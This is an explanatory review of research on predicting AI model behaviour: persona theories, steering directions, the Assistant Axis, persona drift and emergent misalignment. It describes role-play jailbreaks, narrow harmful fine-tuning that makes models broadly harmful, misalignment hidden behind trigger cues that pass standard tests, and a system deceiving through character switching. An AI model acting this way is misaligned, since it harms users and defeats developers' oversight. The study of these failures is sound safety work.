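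A forecaster who used the factor to predict how a model changes between settings would be badly wrong. When Model X moves from setting 1 to setting 3, its honesty rises from 1 to 3. Models that score 2 points higher on honesty also score 2 points higher on tact, so the forecaster would expect Model X's tact to rise from 3 to 5, but it falls to 1. The factor still perfectly predicts which model is more honest and tactful on average.

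Real models could easily behave this way. Better training might improve both honesty and tact, making some models better at both, while an instruction to be blunt makes any given model more honest and less tactful. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* describes a general reason for such reversals in people. Two abilities that draw on the same resource can correlate positively between people because some people have more of it. Within one person, they can correlate negatively because using more of the resource for one ability leaves less for the other.

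Psychologists call a relationship ergodic if it is the same between people as within one person, and they have found many that are not. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes an analysis of six datasets in which people who felt more fear also tended to avoid situations more. The relationship varied much more within individuals, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*, people did a set of mental tasks as part of their daily routine for about half a year. The way one person's scores rose and fell together from day to day differed from the pattern between people, and also from one person to the next.

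Language models may not reverse in the same way, but a general alignment factor doesn't rule it out. Petrova and Burden's analysis uses one average for each model and behaviour. Because each of their scenarios tests a single behaviour, even the scores for individual scenarios don't show whether honesty and privacy protection change together when the setting changes. Finding out would require measuring several behaviours in the same model under the same changes in instructions, tools or user.

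Changes like those in the table would not prove the case-by-case view, because the settings affect all three imaginary models equally, just as they affected novices and experts equally in System A. A developer who had measured Model X in all three settings could therefore measure Model Z in one and forecast its behaviour in the other two exactly, without using the factor.

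## Personas and traits as causes of behaviour

A common factor may summarise behaviours without causing them. The strongest candidate for a cause is the persona, or character, that a model enacts. If a model enacts much the same character for everyone, a developer could learn its traits from a few tests and predict its behaviour in other products, much as people can guess how a friend would act in an unfamiliar situation.

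### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a theory of this kind, which they credit to many earlier writers. Its premises are:

1. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many characters.
2. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant.
3. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the resulting system behaves.

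The first premise rests on what a base model must represent to predict text. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A base model can continue the story plausibly only if it represents what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of text involving forum users, politicians and robots in films.

Developers then give the model transcripts of conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and train it on the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. They ask what sort of character would give that response to that input, and predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character.

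In the strictest version of this idea, training works like updating a probability. Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 10% probability that it is careless. A careful character would give a certain wrong answer 5% of the time, and a careless one 50%. Training on that answer raises the probability of carelessness to (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 53%. The Assistant should then become more careless on unrelated questions too. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

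A forecaster needs the third premise because, even if the first two are true, the Assistant could be a character who behaves very differently from one situation to the next. As an example of what the third premise allows, Marks and colleagues say that someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests can predict that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

### Evidence from training and behaviour

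Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from training with surprisingly wide effects. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. The theory also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model harmful more broadly.

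*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether a model picks up traits from fictional characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of the stories, the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model then held ordinary conversations on 12 topics that weren't in the stories. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on benign stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

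The model also copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the model mostly talked about bees. This fits the idea that the model represents the Assistant as a helpful person.

Other parts of the result fit the persona selection model less well. The training examples were stories that a user had asked for, and writing a story about a vengeful adviser is poor evidence that the writer is vengeful. *Story Imprinting* acknowledges that learning from purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. The harmful trait was also conditional, like the "if … then" profiles of the children at summer camp, so a developer who tested the trained model only on polite users would have concluded that it was safe.

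Marks and colleagues also point to human-like slips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why people crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of hiding a secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, which is familiar from stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained for any of this, so the characters in the pre-training text are a plausible source. But these are single examples of where some behaviour may come from, and they don't show how much of it one could predict.

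Evidence from inside models supports the first two premises more directly. Post-trained models largely reuse the internal representations of their base models. In one comparison cited by Marks and colleagues, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotion as accurately from the internal states of base models as from those of post-trained models.

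Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased, because the reused representations may be easier to interpret than the new ones. They also cite small models that seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during later training. The more developers rely on such training, the less reason we have to expect everything important to come from characters learned earlier.

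Another objection is that the Assistant may not be one coherent character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the Assistant underspecified, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from many different descriptions of assistants. If so, the model could fill them differently in different settings, and the character's traits in one product would be a weaker guide to its traits in another.

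### Behaviour that doesn't fit a character

Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that seem to contradict their theory. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 equals 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first concluded that it does, then answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, although it is hard to imagine such a string persuading a person.

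They explain this by saying that the model is trying to portray the Assistant and failing, just as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who says so, even if the scientist is meant to be competent. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour can be blamed on a poor portrayal. It also limits the theory's use in forecasting, because a wrong price affects a customer in the same way whether or not the Assistant meant well.

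The paper leaves open how complete its account is. At one extreme, the language model could be like a neutral simulator, with all goal-directed behaviour coming from the characters it simulates. At the other, the model could have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant. In between, it might have learned a simple rule for switching between characters.

They illustrate the last possibility with a system that developers train to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, when answering most questions, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when someone asks about those Olympics. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives the user. Someone who measured only Alice's honesty would wrongly predict that the system would share what it knows about the Olympics.

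One experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish these accounts. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose a task. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. Either the Assistant's preferences had influenced text outside its own lines, or the model itself had acquired similar preferences. The difference may not matter much for predicting what users will see, as long as both explanations predict the same behaviour.

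### Finding a trait inside a model

If traits cause behaviour, researchers should be able to find them inside a model and change them. At each layer of a neural network, every token produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activations. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a common way to find the pattern that corresponds to a trait:

1. Write instructions that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite.
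2. Have the model answer the same questions (20 in this case) under both.
3. Use a language model as a judge to discard answers that are incoherent or don't show what the instructions asked for.
4. Average the activations separately for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The result is a direction, v:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

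If the activations were just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in flattering answers and (1, 2) in candid ones, the direction v would be (4, 0). Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction, αv, to its activations h while it writes. A positive α should make the answers more flattering, and a negative α less so.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues used this method to find one direction for each trait they studied, including sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to invent facts. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a direction induced the corresponding behaviour. Training data, instructions and examples in the conversation could strengthen or weaken the same directions. This suggests that different influences on a model act partly through the same internal trait, as the few-mechanism view requires.

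*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the method to 53 traits in open models, both singly and in pairs. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the directions for four traits are informative across the stages of pre-training and after post-training. But it describes them as a summary of what the model represents, not a complete account of the mechanism. A direction can be useful for changing a trait even if it leaves out much of what produces the trait.

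### The Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues began with traits, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They averaged the model's activations over the answers that showed the role, then applied principal component analysis to the averages.

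Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance between roles, which is few given that the activations contain thousands of numbers. The roles were arranged very similarly along the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as ghost and bard were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was close to the extreme of the consultant end. The third component differed much more between the models, so a full map of one model's characters would not apply to the others.

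Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all the roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant along this axis made them more willing to adopt other identities. For example, when told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In the base models, the axis promoted helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. This supports the claim that the Assistant developed from characters learned in pre-training.

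The researchers also tried to keep the models in character. Instead of pushing constantly towards the Assistant, they intervened only when the activations fell below a threshold, τ. With v scaled to a length of 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ as the model's position on the axis, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 5, the rule moves a model at 3 up by 2 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping.

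Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a role. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's own summary), with no loss on four tests of ability. They picked the best of many settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones.

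The researchers also replayed a few longer simulated conversations in which the models had encouraged a user's delusions, isolation or suicidal thoughts. With the same intervention setting, the models answered more cautiously. In this small sample, the intervention therefore also worked in situations quite unlike the jailbreaks.

### One feature for each trait

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested more systematically whether an internal trait has the same effect in different situations. They used one 8-billion-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the five traits of the questionnaire used in PTCBENCH. For each trait, they compared 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation. They broke the model's activations down with a sparse autoencoder into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and identified the features that distinguished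 the two reactions.

Many features could distinguish the reactions without affecting what the model does. Zhang and colleagues therefore strengthened and weakened each candidate feature and checked whether the model's answers changed as expected. They kept one feature for each trait. These features still distinguished the reactions after the researchers reworded the descriptions, so the features did not depend only on particular phrases.

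The researchers then steered the model while it advised users in a separate set of everyday situations. These are the percentages of valid answers in which it chose the option associated with a high level of the trait:

| Trait | Feature weakened | No steering | Feature strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
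| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

All five traits moved in the intended direction, and at least 94% of the answers remained valid. The effect was large for extraversion and neuroticism but negligible for openness, which moved by less than 3 points in total. Telling the model what personality to adopt moved openness by 21 points and extraversion by 36, whereas the extraversion feature moved extraversion by 26. A single feature therefore produces only part of the change that an instruction can.

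Stronger steering can also produce misleading trait scores. When Zhang and colleagues steered with an average difference in activations instead of a single feature, the neuroticism score rose to 92.9%, but only 14.1% of the answers were valid.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the same features affect social ability. Strengthening agreeableness made the model better at managing anger but worse at some tasks that required asserting itself or getting things done. Strengthening neuroticism made it worse at following rules and regulating its goals. They note that these trade-offs resemble findings about people. The resemblance is weaker evidence than the trait scores, because research on people links each trait to so many outcomes that many patterns would match some finding. But the results do show one internal change affecting several behaviours at once, which correlations between models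 could not establish.

The situations in the table were new, but they were all requests for advice with fixed options. The scores are also averages over many situations, so extraversion could rise by 21 points because the model became somewhat more extraverted everywhere, or because it changed completely in a fifth of the situations and not at all in the rest. A developer could predict the model's behaviour in a new situation much better in the first case.

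### Persona drift

Even a stable character is of limited use for predicting behaviour if the model stops playing it. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean that a model moves away from its ordinary Assistant character during a conversation. They had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI.

All three models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with coding and writing. They moved much further away in conversations about emotional problems and about AI. Messages tended to cause this when they pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience feels like, asked for writing in a particular personal voice, or revealed emotional vulnerability. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the models close to the persona or brought them back to it.

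This drift was fairly predictable from what users wrote. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used them to predict where the model's next response would fall on the axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous response. A developer who knows what users will write can therefore predict which conversations will take a model far from the Assistant, but not when it will move. The messages all came from four kinds of conversation, so the predictions could be less accurate for other kinds.

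Even a correct prediction of a model's position would only partly predict harm. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave the models one of 275 roles, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The model's position after the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, which means it explained about 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. Models close to the Assistant very rarely complied. But distance from the Assistant does little to identify which other persona a model has taken on. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, and the demon complied more often.

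The finding about coding may not extend to long sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session at several points and asked the model in the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the manner of an assistant. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

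In 17 of 23 models compared on one long session, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. One model said it had no preference after the filler but named Python after the session. The shift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions produced shifts of a similar size, so the details of a session may not matter much, which would make forecasting easier. But neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted its shift well, so a developer would have to measure each new model.

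Ding and colleagues measured something different from Lu and colleagues. A model can keep to the Assistant's manner while it writes code and lose it when someone then asks a personal question. Ding and colleagues also kept the final question the same in both conditions, and the answers still differed. The earlier conversation must therefore matter too, which the analysis of user messages could not show.

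The sessions affected behaviour that developers care about, as well as harmless choices such as naming a favourite language. After a long session, some models were more likely to add unwanted text when the researchers asked for a single command and nothing else. A short exchange that reminded models how to behave restored the usual manner of nearly all those tested. Other short exchanges seemed to help too, so the reminder may work partly by interrupting the session.

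### Self-reports and behaviour

If the Assistant has stable traits, asking about them might be one way to measure them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a game with rewards and penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

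The models described themselves fairly consistently, but only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would suggest, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable made them report much more agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

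These results don't quite test whether trait scores can help a forecaster. A link in the opposite direction from the human one would still be useful if it were stable. Han and colleagues also analysed each model separately to see whether it behaved differently in runs with higher trait scores. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, there is little variation in its scores to predict behaviour from.

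Models' self-reports are also poor predictors of how their behaviour differs from that of other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 questions written for language models, about habits such as excessive refusal and hedging. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09. People and model judges agreed with each other much better, at 0.51, so the low correlation wasn't simply due to the behaviour being too hard to rate. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its scenarios directly from the questionnaire statements, but self-reports still often failed to predict how the models ranked.

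Self-reports can predict behaviour better when the questions are specific and come in the same session as the task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that, under those conditions, they predicted behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict what people do. When the researchers moved the task to a separate session, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy but still predicted honesty about confidence. The sycophancy result matters more to a developer because every new conversation is a separate session.

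Defenders of the persona view can reply that people also misdescribe themselves, and that a trait is a pattern in what someone does. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) accordingly argues for measuring traits from a model's choices in many structured situations. This preserves the idea of a trait, but a developer can no longer measure one with a quick questionnaire. It also risks circularity, because saying that a model flatters people because it is sycophantic explains nothing if the flattery is the only evidence of sycophancy. The trait has to predict behaviour in situations that the developer did not use to measure it.

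### Steering and ordinary variation

Steering avoids that circularity because researchers change the trait first and then observe the behaviour. But it shows only that a direction can change behaviour, not that it accounts for the differences users normally encounter. Similarly, a large dose of caffeine keeps almost anyone awake, but someone who slept badly last night may have been kept up by a noisy neighbour instead.

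Lu and colleagues' data suggest that personas account for only part of the ordinary variation in a model's activations. When models responded to real chat prompts, the components that distinguished roles explained 19% to 34% of the variance. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the response, which may have little to do with whether it is safe. These percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how much of the variation in behaviour personas explain, which could be higher or lower.

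Capping partly answers this objection because it returns the model to its normal range rather than pushing it to an unusual extreme. Doing so made harmful responses less common, so movement along the axis, or something closely tied to it, must contribute to them. But the clearest numbers come from jailbreaks designed to change the persona, where we would expect the persona to matter most. They don't show how much the persona contributes to other failures, such as giving a customer bad advice about a refund.

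The size of the models is another reason for caution. Researchers need access to a model's weights to read and change its activations, so Zhang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights, and Lu and colleagues used models with 27 to 70 billion weights that answered without reasoning first. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their models was at the frontier. Larger models might have more consistent characters, or they might adapt better to each setting.

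There is some evidence that larger models are more consistent. In Han and colleagues' tests, the links between traits and behaviour matched the direction seen in humans 43% to 50% of the time in the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3 235B, though only the last was clearly better than chance. *Story Imprinting* found that traits spread from characters to the Assistant in both GPT-4.1 and the large open model Kimi K2.6. These experiments support the idea that larger models have characters, but they measured only behaviour, so they can't show whether the same few internal directions cause it.

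## Emergent misalignment: rival explanations compared

Training a model on narrow harmful examples can make it behave harmfully in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The persona selection model explains this as a change in the Assistant's character. Other researchers attribute it to a single direction in the model's activations, or to how closely a new prompt resembles the training examples. These explanations lead to different predictions about untested prompts, so a forecaster needs to know which one to use.

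### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming.

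A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish didn't count. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 preregistered questions were.

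*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) later repeated the comparison with secure code. GPT-4.1's average alignment score was 93.3 before training, 93.6 after training on secure code and 41.9 after insecure code. For GPT-4o, the scores were 93.2, 95.7 and 67.7.

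### What each explanation predicts

According to the persona explanation, someone who slips security holes into code without mentioning them is probably malicious or reckless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. This also explains the teaching control, because the user's request gives the Assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code. If the new character is malicious in general, it should act harmfully whenever a prompt gives it an opportunity, even if the prompt looks nothing like programming.

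The shared-direction explanation is that different kinds of harmful data all strengthen one direction in the model's activations. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. In earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, directions from models trained on different harmful datasets mostly had similarities above 0.8. If this holds generally, a developer could find the direction in one misaligned version of a model and remove it from another, even if the two were trained on different harmful data. The persona explanation could also be true, since the direction might be how the model represents a bad character.

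According to the similarity explanation, training changes how the model responds to certain prompts, and the change carries over to other prompts that the model represents in a similar way. This can happen without a change in the model's character. If this explanation is correct, responses should become less harmful as prompts become less similar to the training data.

### Harm and distance from the training data

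Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this last prediction in 12 combinations of a model and a dataset. They used six open models and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Before any harmful training, they recorded each model's activations at the last token of every prompt. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and calculated how far each new prompt was from that average:

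distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the new prompt and the training average

Suppose each prompt's activations are two numbers, and two training prompts are at (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0). A new prompt at (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of (4 × 3 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 0.8 with this average, so its distance is 0.2. For a new prompt at (3, 4), the similarity is 9 / 15 = 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. The trained model should tend to give a more harmful answer to the prompt at (4, 3).

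The new prompts were 822 messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Li and colleagues had kept only messages that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil. GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of the answers that the models gave after the harmful training. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average scores. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across the 12 combinations. It was −0.07 in the original models, so the relationship came from the training.

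This is a strong result for groups of prompts, but averaging within groups removes much of the noise. If the relationship is roughly linear and the rest of the variation is independent noise, a correlation of about −0.23 for single prompts would produce −0.73 for groups of 20. Distance would then explain only about 5% of the variance across single prompts. A forecaster could say which kinds of prompt are riskiest, but not whether a particular prompt will get a harmful answer.

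Li and colleagues also reported the correlation from whichever layer of each network gave the highest value, so the figure somewhat overstates the relationship, although the pattern appeared across many layers. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.60 on 200 answers). Random grading errors would weaken the relationship rather than create it, but a judge that is harsher on certain kinds of prompt could make it look stronger or weaker than it is.

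Distance from the training data may also be a proxy for how much freedom a prompt leaves in how to answer. For the three advice datasets, prompts that left more freedom tended to be closer to the training data, and such prompts may give a model more room to be harmful. The insecure-code dataset showed no such pattern. The correlation can also depend on how distance is measured. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, it changed sign when the researchers used straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity.

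In a further experiment, Li and colleagues rewrote the same training content either as advice or as code to complete, then asked the models the eight original questions. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. The similarity explanation predicts this difference, because the questions are ordinary conversation and so resemble advice more than code. The persona explanation doesn't obviously predict it, since bad medical advice should reveal the same character in either format.

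### One direction or several

Li and colleagues also extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different data. These are the average cosine similarities across layers:

| Model | Datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
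| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree when the datasets have a similar format and mostly disagree when they don't. The earlier finding of a shared direction may therefore have depended on comparing similar datasets.

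After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the direction found in this version reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version increased it to 15.28%. A developer who relied on the shared-direction explanation and removed the insecure-code direction would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers. It is unclear why removing a nearly perpendicular direction had such a large effect, and this test covered only one model and one pair of datasets.

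Different training data can also produce different kinds of harm. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a share of the possible increase, so a behaviour that rose from 50% to 75% of answers scored 0.5. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

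Some of this difference comes from comparing different models as well as different datasets. The standard rate also explained about 60% of the variance in the eight behaviours, which suggests that they share much of the effect. But a single evil character or a single direction would not by itself explain the rest.

### Models that pass the standard questions

In the original experiment, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the coding examples. Dubiński and colleagues investigated whether this dependence on context could hide misalignment after developers try to prevent it. They call the result conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well on ordinary questions but badly when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data.

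One common precaution is to dilute harmful data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2%. The rates were much higher when an added instruction asked for answers in a code-like format. With only 20% insecure code, they were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, and with 90%, they were 25.0% and 43.3%. The answers were harmful in the same broad way as before, so the cue had brought back more than insecure programming.

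Training on good conversations afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the code-like instruction.

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected. Training a model to write bad code under an instruction to be malicious puts less pressure on it to become malicious when the instruction is absent. But the instruction can become a cue for the bad behaviour. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time in the format used for training. In nine of ten runs, inoculation largely prevented this when the instruction was absent, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some instructions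 with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, apparently because they shared a few words with the original.

These tests may exaggerate the problem in commercial models. Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when they trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this setup by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation instruction, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

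GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching control data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. An innocent reason for the code may therefore have confined the misalignment to a narrower context in GPT-4.1 rather than preventing it.

### Harm from harmless examples

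Even when nothing is wrong with the training data, a model can give misaligned answers to new questions that resemble it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on appropriate advice, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding, then asked similarly worded questions about people, for example at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Fine-tuning on advice about sharing research data likewise made the models worse at protecting app users' private data.

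The researchers call this context confusion. Unlike emergent misalignment, it was mostly limited to questions that resembled the training data. The rate never exceeded 2% on the eight standard questions, so a developer who used only those would have missed the problem. The directions for the different kinds of harm were nearly perpendicular.

Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, and the models represented the two sets similarly before training. To check whether this similarity caused the misalignment, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the test questions from those for the training questions during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases, although the models also learned the training data somewhat less well. The result is more direct evidence for the similarity explanation than a correlation, but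 it covers only models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

Adding 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably fix the privacy problem, whereas 50 good examples about private data reduced it to about its original level. A developer can therefore correct the behaviour with few examples, but only after finding out which contexts are at risk.

### The persona account's reply

Defenders of the persona explanation can answer that a character doesn't have to behave the same way everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results as "conditional personas", which a model adopts in some contexts but not others. This is reasonable, and resembles the children who were aggressive only when adults warned them. But a forecaster then needs a rule for when each persona will appear, and the persona explanation doesn't supply one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026)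 notes that the persona selection model also doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

Li and colleagues argue more strongly that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models when simply instructed to be evil. Distance and harmfulness correlated at −0.75 on average after training, but at −0.08 under the instruction. However, the models differed widely under the instruction. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, about as strong as Olmo's −0.65 after training. A character learned from examples may also differ from one that a model adopts on request, so this comparison doesn't refute the persona explanation.

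Nadaf's experiments are the best evidence on the other side. He gave Qwen2.5 14B identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. He extracted a small set of directions, called a subspace, from these differences before any harmful training. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout harmful training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. When he added the subspace to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

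The model therefore already contained something that could produce broad harm, as the persona explanation predicts. This needn't contradict the low similarities Li and colleagues found, because two perpendicular directions can lie within the same subspace. But removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have blocked harmful learning of any kind. Removing it after training eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast between malicious and educational code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. These results come from one independent researcher's work on one model.

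*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from four open models. Strengthening a single internal feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the features in misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

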